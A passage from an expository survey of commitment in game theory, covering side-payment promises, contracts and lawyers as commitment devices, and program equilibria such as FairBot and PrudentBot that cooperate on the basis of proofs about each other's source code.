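| **Only Row cooperates** | 8, 60 | 24, 44 |
| **Only Column cooperates** | 52, 8 | 40, 20 |
| **Both defect** | 28, 24 | 28, 24 |

Once the promises are made, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, but defecting is still the best reply to defection. The promises turn the dilemma into a coordination problem, like the stag hunt. In Game 1 this happens whenever Row promises between 8 and 16 and Column promises between 12 and 20, and every such pair of promises can be part of an equilibrium with cooperation.

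A player who has promised 12 may be unable to save 1 by promising 11, because mutual defection would also be an equilibrium of the resulting game. Cooperation would still be an equilibrium, but Charness and colleagues point out that the other player may credibly respond to the lower offer by defecting. The amount a player has to promise therefore depends on what the other insists on, whereas in the standard dilemma the payoffs alone determined the figure of 2.

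Charness and colleagues ran nine sessions with 16 students each, three sessions per game. In two of the three the players could promise payments, and the third served as a control. Everyone played 25 periods, with partners drawn at random from a group of four, and earned about 15 dollars for an hour. The share of choices that were cooperative came out as follows:

| | Without promises | With promises |
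|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| **Game 2** | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| **Game 3** | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The effect is large and appears in all three games, but cooperation remains far from universal, partly because only about 68% of the pairs of promises made mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the game that followed. Cooperation was lowest when they did not. It was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when a promise was only just large enough, leaving at least one player indifferent, and another 18 to 38 points higher when both promises were larger than necessary.

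The rest seems to be a matter of coordination. In theory all adequate promises are equivalent, but the students responded to them differently. In Game 1, among pairs consistent with an equilibrium in which both cooperate, both players cooperated 77% of the time when the two promises were equal, 52% when the promises narrowed the gap between the players' payoffs from mutual cooperation, and 40% when they widened it. Only 22 of 169 pairs had equal promises, so the 77% figure is rough.

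There are at least two possible reasons why Game 3 had the lowest rate. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation added only 20 to the players' combined payoff, compared with 40 in the other two games. Game 3 is also the only one in which mutual defection can follow adequate promises in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In Games 1 and 2, a player who expected mutual defection could do better by offering enough to make sure the other cooperated, but in Game 3 such an offer can cost more than it brings in.

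The conditions in these experiments were favourable to cooperation. Charness and colleagues recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science. Players could not make a payment depend on their own action, so neither could return the other's promise and exploit him. In all three games, defecting also gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, and in such games cooperation should survive even if richer promises are allowed. The experiments support Varian's mechanism but do not test Jackson and Wilkie's objection.

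### Small promises over many rounds

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players make all their promises at the same time. *Alternate contracts for side payments* lets two players take turns making offers and finds that more efficient equilibria of the base game then survive. Geffner and colleagues go further and limit the size of each promise.

In each round of the scheme, both players add to their earlier promises, up to a small cap for each outcome. They may promise to pay each other or to destroy money. Both then vote on whether to continue. If either votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

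The cap matters because Row exploited Column by offering 1.1, which gave Column a reason to cooperate against a defector. Mutual defection was then no longer an equilibrium, so Column could not fall back on it. An offer of 0.1 is too small to give Column that reason.

In the standard dilemma with a cap of 0.1, suppose each player promises in every round to destroy a further 0.1 of his own payoff if he alone defects. After 20 rounds a lone defector gets 3 instead of 5, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium, and the players stop and cooperate. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and both defect. Whatever the deviator promised in that round, defecting is still the best reply to defection, so he gets no more than 1. If both follow the plan, nobody defects alone, so no payoff is destroyed.

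The steps resemble those of Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games, but here players can cooperate even though they know which step is last. A player who refuses to make the last of the 20 promises gets 1 from mutual defection, while making it would have given him 3. In the disarmament version of the dilemma, defecting stayed attractive to the end, so the player who made the last concession got nothing in return.

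Geffner and colleagues prove a general theorem about any equilibrium of the base game that remains an equilibrium when the payoffs change slightly. If the cap is small enough, the players can reach the highest total payoff and divide it in any way that gives each of them strictly more than that equilibrium does. In the dilemma, they can divide the total of 6 in any way that gives both more than 1. If the players can destroy money but not transfer it, they can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for both than the equilibrium, such as mutual cooperation.

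Transfers matter when the outcome with the highest total payoff divides it unevenly. In another of their examples, two players get 0 each if both choose A, −2 each if they choose differently, and 10 and −3 if both choose B. If there were only one round of promises, player 1 would offer just 1, the least that makes B a best reply to B. Player 2 would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 he gets when both choose A. If promises are instead capped at 1 per round, player 1 can promise 1 in each of six rounds, with both players understanding that they will choose A if he stops early. Both then choose B and get 4 and 3.

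This understanding is rather demanding. After four rounds, both choosing B would already be an equilibrium and would give them 6 and 1. If player 1 then refused to go on, they would have to choose A and get nothing, although both would know they could do better with B. The threat satisfies subgame perfection, but if the players could still talk, both would gain by agreeing to abandon it.

It also matters that the starting equilibrium survives small changes. Geffner and colleagues describe a game in which both players get 5 at an equilibrium where each is indifferent between staying and moving to another action. One player can break the other's indifference with an arbitrarily small promise and then stop the process. The only equilibrium left gives him at least 9 and the other player about 2. Most equilibria are not so fragile, but the example shows that a cap protects a player only if the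 equilibrium he falls back on can survive small changes.

Mutual defection is also stable under this scheme. If both players expect to stop at once and defect, no single capped promise can change the outcome, whereas one large promise was enough to end mutual defection in Varian's mechanism. The cap protects the fallback outcome, which in the dilemma is mutual defection. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can have inefficient equilibria, but argue that these can't be much worse than those of the original game, since any player can stop after the first round. Players may also disagree about which division of the gain to aim for. The suggested remedy is a default, such as an equal split, for when they have no explicit agreement.

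### Payments and advice

So far both players have known everything that matters to their payoffs. A shopkeeper often knows whether a product is sound when the customer doesn't, and he profits from a sale either way, so the customer has little reason to believe his recommendation. Promising a refund if the product is defective makes the recommendation more believable. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies promises of this kind. A sender learns the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. Before the sender learns the state, either player or both may promise to pay the other, or to destroy money, depending on the state and the action. Someone verifies the state afterwards and enforces the promises.

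One might think that giving both players this power could only help. Geffner shows otherwise with a small example, in which the two states are equally likely and the sender's payoff comes first:

| | Receiver chooses 0 | Receiver chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Left state** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Right state** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without promises, the sender wants action 0 in both states, so the receiver learns nothing from his message. The receiver chooses 0, which gives him 2 on average instead of 1. The sender gets 4, and the total is 6, the highest possible.

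Now suppose the sender promises to destroy 5 if the receiver chooses 0 in the right state, and the receiver promises to destroy 12 in the same case. The sender then wants 0 in the left state and 1 in the right state, so he reports the state truthfully and the receiver acts on the report. They destroy nothing. But because the receiver now chooses 1 in the right state, their payoffs there add up to 2 instead of 4. The sender's average payoff falls from 4 to 2, the receiver's rises from 2 to 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

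The sender would like to return to the original outcome, but the receiver's promise prevents it. If the sender withdraws his own promise, the receiver ignores his messages. Always choosing 0 would then cost the receiver 12 half the time, so the receiver always chooses 1 and the sender gets 0. Paying the receiver to choose 0 would cost the sender 5 on average, more than the 4 it is worth to him. The receiver has no reason to withdraw his promise either, because he would then ignore the messages, choose 0 and get 2 instead of 3. Each promise is the unique best reply to the other. The original total of 6 is also an equilibrium outcome of the game with promises, so the players may avoid the loss, but the rules don't ensure it.

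The order of the promises changes these results. Geffner compares three possibilities:

| Who promises first | Lowest total in equilibrium | Is there always an efficient equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Both at once** | Can be lower than without promises | No |
| **Sender** | The best total from one fixed action | No |
| **Receiver** | Can be lower than without promises | Yes |

If the sender promises first, he faces no earlier promise from the receiver and can then promise enough to keep the receiver on whichever fixed action has the highest total, which is 6 in the example. This doesn't protect outcomes where the action should depend on the state. In another of Geffner's examples, two states are equally likely and the players want opposite actions in each. The sender gains 3 from his preferred action and the receiver gains 2 from his, so the best total is 3, while either fixed action yields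 2.5 on average. No equilibrium does better than 2.5 if the promises are simultaneous or the sender makes his first. If the receiver goes first, he can attach large penalties to outcomes that the efficient plan avoids, leaving the sender no attractive alternative. The same penalties can also hold the sender to a worse plan.

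## Agents and contracts that respond to the other side's agent or contract

Instead of promising to pay, a player can give up the choice of action by hiring an agent with irrevocable instructions or signing a contract that fixes what he will do. If the agent's instructions depend on whom the other player has hired, the agent can serve the same purpose as the pledge in the first section, in almost any game.

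### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues call any such agent, contract or rule a commitment device. Each player has a set of devices to choose from, and a table lists the action each device takes against each of the other player's devices. Any table is allowed, as long as every cell contains exactly one pair of actions.

The two shops that promised to undercut each other break this rule because no pair of prices can keep both promises, which leaves their cell empty. Each shop could instead promise to charge 50 less than the price *printed in the other's advertisement*. If both print 500, both sell at 450. The newspaper or a court would have to reject advertisements that leave a cell empty. Howard's levels are unnecessary because each device responds to the other device, not to the action that the other device produces.

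For a set of devices to be voluntary, each player must have, for every action in the base game, a neutral device that takes that action whatever the other player has chosen. Each of the other player's devices must also respond in the same way to all of these neutral devices. The other player can therefore see that he has not committed himself, but cannot see which action he will take.

Their example is a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and can hire a lawyer or act in person. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's type. With the payoffs of the standard dilemma, hers first, the commitment game looks like this:

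| | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He cooperates in person | He is aggressive in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She hires a flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **She hires a tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **She cooperates in person** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **She is aggressive in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the pledge, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant: it never gives a spouse less than any other choice and sometimes gives her more. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, but so is any pair of choices in which each spouse either hires a tough lawyer or is aggressive in person.

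The fee she will pay for a flexible lawyer depends on how likely she thinks he is to hire one. If she puts that probability at q, hiring one herself is worth 2q more to her than being aggressive in person, so even when q is small, a lawyer who charges less than 2q is worth hiring.

The table also shows a drawback of keeping uncommitted players' intentions private. A flexible lawyer can't tell whether a spouse acting in person means to cooperate or be aggressive, so the lawyer is aggressive in both cases.

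### When no single outcome is good enough

Results of this kind are called folk theorems. The best-known one shows that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any payoffs that give each player at least his individually rational payoff. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove a version for games that players play once, through agents. If everyone can see the agents' contracts, any efficient outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game of hiring agents. They demonstrate this for a duopoly.

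Kalai and colleagues describe the reach of that theorem more narrowly. As they state it, the target must be a definite pair of actions that improves on some equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Some games have no such equilibrium, and in others no definite pair of actions is good enough. Their game Fight-or-relinquish is of the latter kind:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
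| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can secure 2 by fighting, and no cell gives both of them more than 2. They could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who relinquishes. They could take turns if they played repeatedly, but here they play only once.

The players do worse if they randomise separately. If each fights with probability p, each gets 10p − 8p² on average, which is at most 3⅛, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Kalai and colleagues find the same maximum for equal payoffs in a variant of this game under Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, in which each player's program randomises independently. A mediator who tosses the coin but only advises the players doesn't help either. Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so a player advised to relinquish would fight.

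The players therefore need a binding lottery that neither can rig. Each submits a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The two numbers are added and the whole-number part of the sum is dropped, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below one half, player 2 relinquishes; otherwise player 1 does. Either player can keep the lottery fair by drawing his number uniformly at random, because the result is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number the other submits.

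### The commitment folk theorem

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some joint lottery over the cells of the payoff table gives the players those payoffs on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every two-player game with finitely many actions, there is one voluntary set of devices that makes every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs an equilibrium outcome.

The proof builds the set directly. Each device has three parts:

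1. a proposal, which assigns a probability to every cell of the payoff table;
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action.

If the two proposals are identical, the players combine their numbers as above. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per cell, each as long as the cell's proposed probability, and play the actions in the cell whose segment contains the combined number. If the proposals differ, each player takes his fallback action. A player may leave his proposal blank, in which case both players always take their fallback actions. These blank devices are the neutral ones that make the set voluntary.

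To support a given pair of payoffs, both players submit the proposal that produces it. Each draws his number uniformly and chooses the fallback that holds the other player to his individually rational payoff. Neither player can gain by choosing his number differently, because the other's number already makes the lottery fair. Changing only the fallback has no effect while the proposals match. A player who changes his proposal, or leaves it blank, faces the other's fallback and gets no more than his individually rational payoff. In Fight-or-relinquish the fallback is to fight, so a player who abandons the proposal worth 5 gets at most 2.

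The harshest fallback is sometimes random. Kalai and colleagues give a variant in which players can fight in two styles, and one player does better when the styles match while the other does better when they differ. The other player can exploit a punisher whose style is predictable, so the punisher has to choose his style at random. He does this before submitting his device, because the devices themselves do not randomise. A device that could read the fallback and adapt to it would make this randomisation useless, so the proof depends on excluding such devices from the set.

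The full set of devices is infinite. A finite set is enough if the players accept probabilities in multiples of 1/n, and for a coin toss each player only has to choose between two numbers. Kalai and colleagues show that, in games whose payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set can produce all the feasible and individually rational payoffs exactly only if they form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, which they do in few games.

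### A contract with sealed envelopes

Kalai and colleagues put the lottery into an ordinary contract for a case such as a custody dispute, in which two people want something they cannot divide:

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each player signs the contract and submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, player 1 insists and player 2 yields, and if the numbers differ, the players swap roles. No outsider has to toss a coin to assign the roles. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever number the other submits.

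The players can do without envelopes. Each multiplies either two or three primes to make a very large number and submits it openly. The contract depends on whether both players used the same number of primes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can in practice work out how many primes a player used, but the player can prove it at once by revealing them. The contract would also have to specify what happens if a player sees that he has lost and refuses to reveal his primes.

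### Too many stable agreements

A weakness of the theorem is that it allows many stable agreements and does not determine which one the players will reach. In the standard dilemma, Row and Column could agree to cooperate with probability one third and to let Row defect alone with probability two thirds. Row would get 4⅓ on average, and Column would get 1, the same as from mutual defection. That agreement is stable, and so are the same agreement with the roles reversed, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and every agreement in between that gives each player at least 1 on average.

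They also have to make exactly the same proposal. Suppose each player in the custody dispute proposes the outcome he likes best. Because the proposals differ, the rules of the proof trigger the same punishment that makes agreements stable, even though both players wanted to agree. Each takes the action that holds the other to his minimum, which here means insisting with probability 0.6. Each then gets 1.2 on average, although even the other player's proposal would have given him 2.

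Kalai and colleagues expect communication to solve much of this coordination problem. Their example is an estate agent's office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. Two people who could not talk would be unlikely to pick the same contract, but people who can talk usually manage it, even though nothing they say is binding. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters study contracts with a milder fallback. If the contracts do not agree, they are void, and each player may act as he likes in the original game. Players then lose less by disagreeing, but the threat of returning to ordinary play deters deviation less than the threat of holding a player to his minimum payoff.

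Talking may help the players agree, but not necessarily on a good outcome. Kalai and colleagues suggested looking for sets of devices that allow only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a draft marked preliminary and incomplete, addresses efficiency. In it, a planner who does not know which game the players face sets the rules by which they commit. In each round, the players take turns publicly naming the strategy they would bind themselves to, then take turns accepting or rejecting the whole package. If both accept, the package binds them. If either rejects, they start another round, and if the last round also fails, they play without commitments.

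One round is enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the players reach no agreement, both defect and get 1. If Row names cooperation, Column could name defection, but Row would reject that package, so Column names cooperation and both get 3. If Row names defection, he can't expect more than 1, because Column would reject any package in which only Column cooperates. Row therefore names cooperation. Mutual defection, which was stable with the lawyers, is no longer an equilibrium outcome.

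Other games need more rounds. Suppose both players get 1 without an agreement. If Row names A, Column can complete the package so that Row and Column get either 4 and 4 or 2 and 6. If Row names B, the only package both would accept gives them 3 and 2. With one round, Row avoids A, because Column would choose 2 and 6 and Row would have to accept it rather than get 1. Row therefore names B and they get 3 and 2, although 4 and 4 is better for both. With two rounds, Row can reject 2 and 6 in the first and count on getting 3 in the second. Column can foresee this, so he chooses 4 and 4 when Row names A.

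Xiong's general proof uses the same idea. Either player can reject everything in the first round and receive what he would have got with one round fewer, so adding a round never hurts either player. If the shorter game would have ended inefficiently, the extra round makes both players strictly better off. Because the game has finitely many outcomes, these improvements can't continue forever, so with enough rounds every subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient. The result requires that a player is never indifferent between two outcomes unless the other player is too. Without this condition, Xiong proves only that some equilibrium is efficient.

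The main theorem covers games in which the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. For other games, Xiong keeps the guarantee for all equilibria by imposing a severe penalty on everyone if they never agree. The players then can't decline to commit, as they can with voluntary devices. He also offers a version without that penalty, in which the players vote simultaneously in the last round and a single acceptance makes the package binding. This version guarantees at least one efficient equilibrium, but it lets one player bind another who voted no. None of the versions makes the outcome fair, and all need someone with authority to impose the procedure.

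### Agents the other side cannot see

The lawyers can respond to each other only because each knows the other's type. If types were hidden, a flexible lawyer would have nothing to respond to, and clients would be as tempted to hire a tough lawyer in secret as players are to defect in the original dilemma. Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* likewise treats an agent's pay contract as a commitment device when it is observable and irreversible.

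Economists have disagreed about how much secret contracts can change a game. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that unobserved agents cannot really change a game's equilibrium. They contrast it with *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997), which argues that secret contracts may still change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria, a stricter class than Nash equilibria. Kalai and colleagues leave the question open for their own commitment devices. They think a fully developed theory should allow commitments that players can observe only partially and tighten gradually.

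### Private information

When each player knows something the other doesn't, a player's choice of commitment device can convey information. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure buried with equal probability in one of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there, and player 2 lives at the second and knows whether it is there. Both must go to the right place to dig it up, and they can't communicate. The best they can do is for each to stay home if the treasure is there and go to the other's home if it isn't. This fails when the treasure is in the third place.

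Each player can now choose between two devices. A stubborn device sends its owner to his own home. A flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at his home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always find it.

Those two want the same thing, but players with opposed interests may prefer to mislead each other, which limits what commitments can achieve. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) considers players who each know only their own information when they commit. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, individually rational given what each player knows, and incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by acting as if his information were different. As in the theorem without private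 information, a single commitment game can produce all of these payoffs.

The extra condition can rule out peace. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 offers to split a territory worth 1, and the countries fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. For illustration, suppose that country 2 wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and that country 1 believes country 2 is strong with probability 0.1.

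A strong country 2 refuses any share below 0.7, and a weak one refuses any share below 0.1. Country 1 offers 0.1 because that earns it 0.82 on average, while offering 0.7 would leave it with 0.3. If country 2 is strong, they fight, with expected payoffs of 0.1 for country 1 and 0.7 for country 2. Both would have done better with a split of 0.25 and 0.75.

If the two countries agreed in advance that country 2 would get 0.75 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. An agreement that always keeps the peace can remove that temptation only by giving both types the same share, and a strong country 2 would accept no less than 0.7. That would leave country 1 with at most 0.3, but it could get 0.64 on average by fighting. So no agreement that always avoids war meets Forges's conditions.

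Inspectors could verify how strong country 2's army is. In many settings, players who can prove their private information reveal it, because others assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. But here the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences, which country 1 could then attack. If country 2 would lose more from such an attack than the 0.05 it gains from peace, it keeps the inspectors out even when its army is strong.

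DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional too. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise the device reveals nothing, and country 2 fights. Country 1's average payoff rises from 0.82 to 0.835, a strong country 2's payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.75, and a weak country 2 still gets 0.1. A weak country 2 can't pass as strong because the inspectors would find out.

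DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the players can reach every feasible payoff that is individually rational given what each knows, so the payoffs no longer need to be incentive compatible. The devices must withhold information from a player who deviates, because some punishments work only if that player remains uninformed. The theorem assumes that players can prove what they know. If they can only make claims about it, Forges's result applies instead.

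DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and power to commit that their devices require. An AI agent that lets others read its code to check its commitments might also reveal its private information. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only the decisions that their devices produce. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Agents trained separately by different developers might still be unable to understand each other's commitments.

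### Agents that learn to propose and accept

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which agents make commitments without inspecting each other. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other's proposal, and accepts or rejects the pair. If both accept, the environment carries out the proposed actions; otherwise, both agents act freely. A proposal covers only the current situation, so the agents need not reveal how they would respond to anything else.

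Each agent learns by trial and error what to propose, what to accept and how to act when there is no agreement. It tries to maximise its own long-run reward. To do this, it estimates how changing its proposal would change the other agent's willingness to accept, and adjusts the proposal accordingly, whereas many learning agents treat the other agent as a fixed part of their surroundings. The agents can see each other's decision rules during training in one version of the method, but have to estimate them in another.

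Zhu and colleagues first tested this on a dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. In results averaged over ten runs, both versions settled on mutual cooperation, though the agents that had to estimate each other's rules wavered more before settling. The agents learned to propose and accept cooperation almost always, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. A mediator trained to maximise the total reward came second. Ordinary learners without a means of commitment ended in mutual defection, as did agents that could agree on payments. Promised payments can make cooperation stable in theory, so the failure of the agents that used them probably reflects how they learned, though Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts.

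The next test extended the conflict to 16 moves on a line of squares. Each agent starts at one end and gains by advancing towards the other's end, but the other agent loses twice as much as the advancing agent gains. The agents with commitments gradually learned to stay at their own ends, and none of the agents using other methods settled on this.

A third game resembles Fight-or-relinquish, because no single pair of actions is good for both:

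| | Agent 2 plays A₁ | Agent 2 plays A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A₁** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays A₂** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Any one-step agreement that helps one agent hurts the other, so at least one has reason to reject it. Over 16 repetitions, both could do better by taking turns, but an agent whose turn it is to lose would rather play A₂. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the agents commit to several steps at once. The agents learned to alternate, which gives each a total of 1 over every two steps, compared with 0 without commitments. Alternation serves the same purpose as the lottery in a game played once, and it needs a binding agreement for the same reason.

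These results are relevant to the problem of too many equilibria but do not solve it. Zhu and colleagues point out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium of their scheme in the dilemma, and that agents may explore too little to find the better one. Their training method has an optional penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. With the penalty, groups of two, three, five and ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals in a game where agents contribute to a common pool. An agent trained this way is not purely self-interested when it makes proposals, because the penalty includes losses to others, but it can still reject any proposal that does not suit it.

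The agents also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Zhu and colleagues infer from this that a partner who always proposes defection could not exploit them. The agents learned just as readily to accept plans in which they defected while the other cooperated. In the main experiments, they learned alongside others using the same method, in small games where the environment enforced every agreement. An agent dealing with an unfamiliar partner would first have to establish that the partner's acceptance was binding.

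## Programs that read each other's code

Two agents can check each other's commitments if each can read the code that will act for the other. In a program game, the players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs in the base game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

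Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a 2004 paper of that name. A program is a commitment device in Kalai and colleagues' sense, with code in place of a table of responses. Every cell of their tables had to contain an action, but two programs that each wait for the other's answer never finish, so they never produce one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore assumes either that every program halts or that a program that runs forever counts as defecting.

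The idea is older than the term. In the 1980s, the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested that idealised computers could exchange their code before playing, though he still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014). Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 (not the Nigel Howard of the metagames) each described a program that cooperates. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program through Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book and Tennenholtz's paper.

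### Cooperating with an exact copy

The program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It needs its own code for the comparison, but it can't contain a full copy of itself, since that copy would have to contain another. Programmers solve this by storing the program's text with a gap in it, together with an instruction to fill the gap with the stored text.

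If both players submit this program in the standard dilemma, the two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, as with the pledge in the first section. The pair of programs is therefore a program equilibrium.

The comparison is also the program's weakness, because it doesn't determine what the other program would do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to the code makes the two texts differ without changing how the code runs. Both programs then defect and each player gets 1. Changing a single character has the same effect, as does writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. Either player could fix the mismatch by copying the other's version, but they submit their programs at the same time.

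A player could give its program a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that someone would have to choose those programs in advance, and that the player's program would still defect against any program left off the list.

### What exact copies can sustain

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain much more than mutual cooperation. If a pair of strategies, which may be randomised independently, gives both players at least their individually rational payoffs on average, some program equilibrium produces those average payoffs. In that equilibrium, both players submit the same code, which contains instructions for each role. Each program follows the instructions for its role if the codes match, and otherwise holds the other player to his individually rational payoff.

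In the standard dilemma, this includes the previous section's unequal agreement, which gives Row 4⅓ and Column 1. Row's program defects with probability two thirds and Column's always cooperates. In every efficient agreement in that game, at least one player always cooperates, so at most one randomises and independent randomisation is enough.

Elsewhere, independent randomisation is a real restriction, because the commitment folk theorem allows joint lotteries. In the custody dispute, the sealed envelopes gave each player 2.5. If the players randomise independently and receive equal payoffs, they can't get more than 1.25 each, because half the time both insist or both yield. That is barely above the 1.2 each can secure alone. They could do better if each program carried a number drawn beforehand, as Kalai and colleagues' devices do, and ignored that number when comparing code.

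### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof starts from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers, so these axioms can be used to prove facts about programs. If the axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so a player who faces it never gets more than 3.

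When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it seems that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

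1. Suppose S has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and a proof that the second does.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other and cooperates, so S is true.
3. These two steps rely only on the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce them. It therefore proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

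The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence, L, which reads "If L is provable, then S is true." Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove L, and by checking that proof it can also prove that L is provable. From these two results it can prove S. We already have "if S is provable, then S is true", so S is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then S is true, which is L itself. This argument is a proof of L, so L is provable and S follows.

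The two FairBots don't need to share any text. They cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. The *Note on the Compatibility* shows that FairBot also cooperates with the copying program described below, which uses no proofs.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. This makes the equilibrium less secure, because a player who faces FairBot loses nothing by submitting an unconditional cooperator instead, and the other player would then gain by defecting.

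Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against an unconditional cooperator. For the extra check, it adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. It needs this axiom because FairBot defects against a defector when its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency, which it cannot do.

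### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search forever. Critch gives FairBot a limit of k characters per proof and proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Two FairBots defect if k is too small, but cooperate if it is above some value. The same holds for any two programs that cooperate whenever they can find a short enough proof that the other will, provided the permitted proof length grows suitably with the length of the other program's code.

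This makes the programs computable but not practical, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out how such programs would behave by proving theorems about them instead of running the searches, and checks the results with the proof assistant Lean.

One of their results shows how much the default action matters. They call the length-limited FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other once the limit on proof length is large enough, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot, with the two actions swapped.

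When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program is the other with the actions swapped. To prove the result, Duclaux and colleagues swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, which leaves a valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot must be the one that defects. In the standard dilemma, DupocBot's owner would get 5 and CupodBot's owner 0.

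### Cooperating by simulation

Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it, but if two programs each begin by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored that code and played at random.

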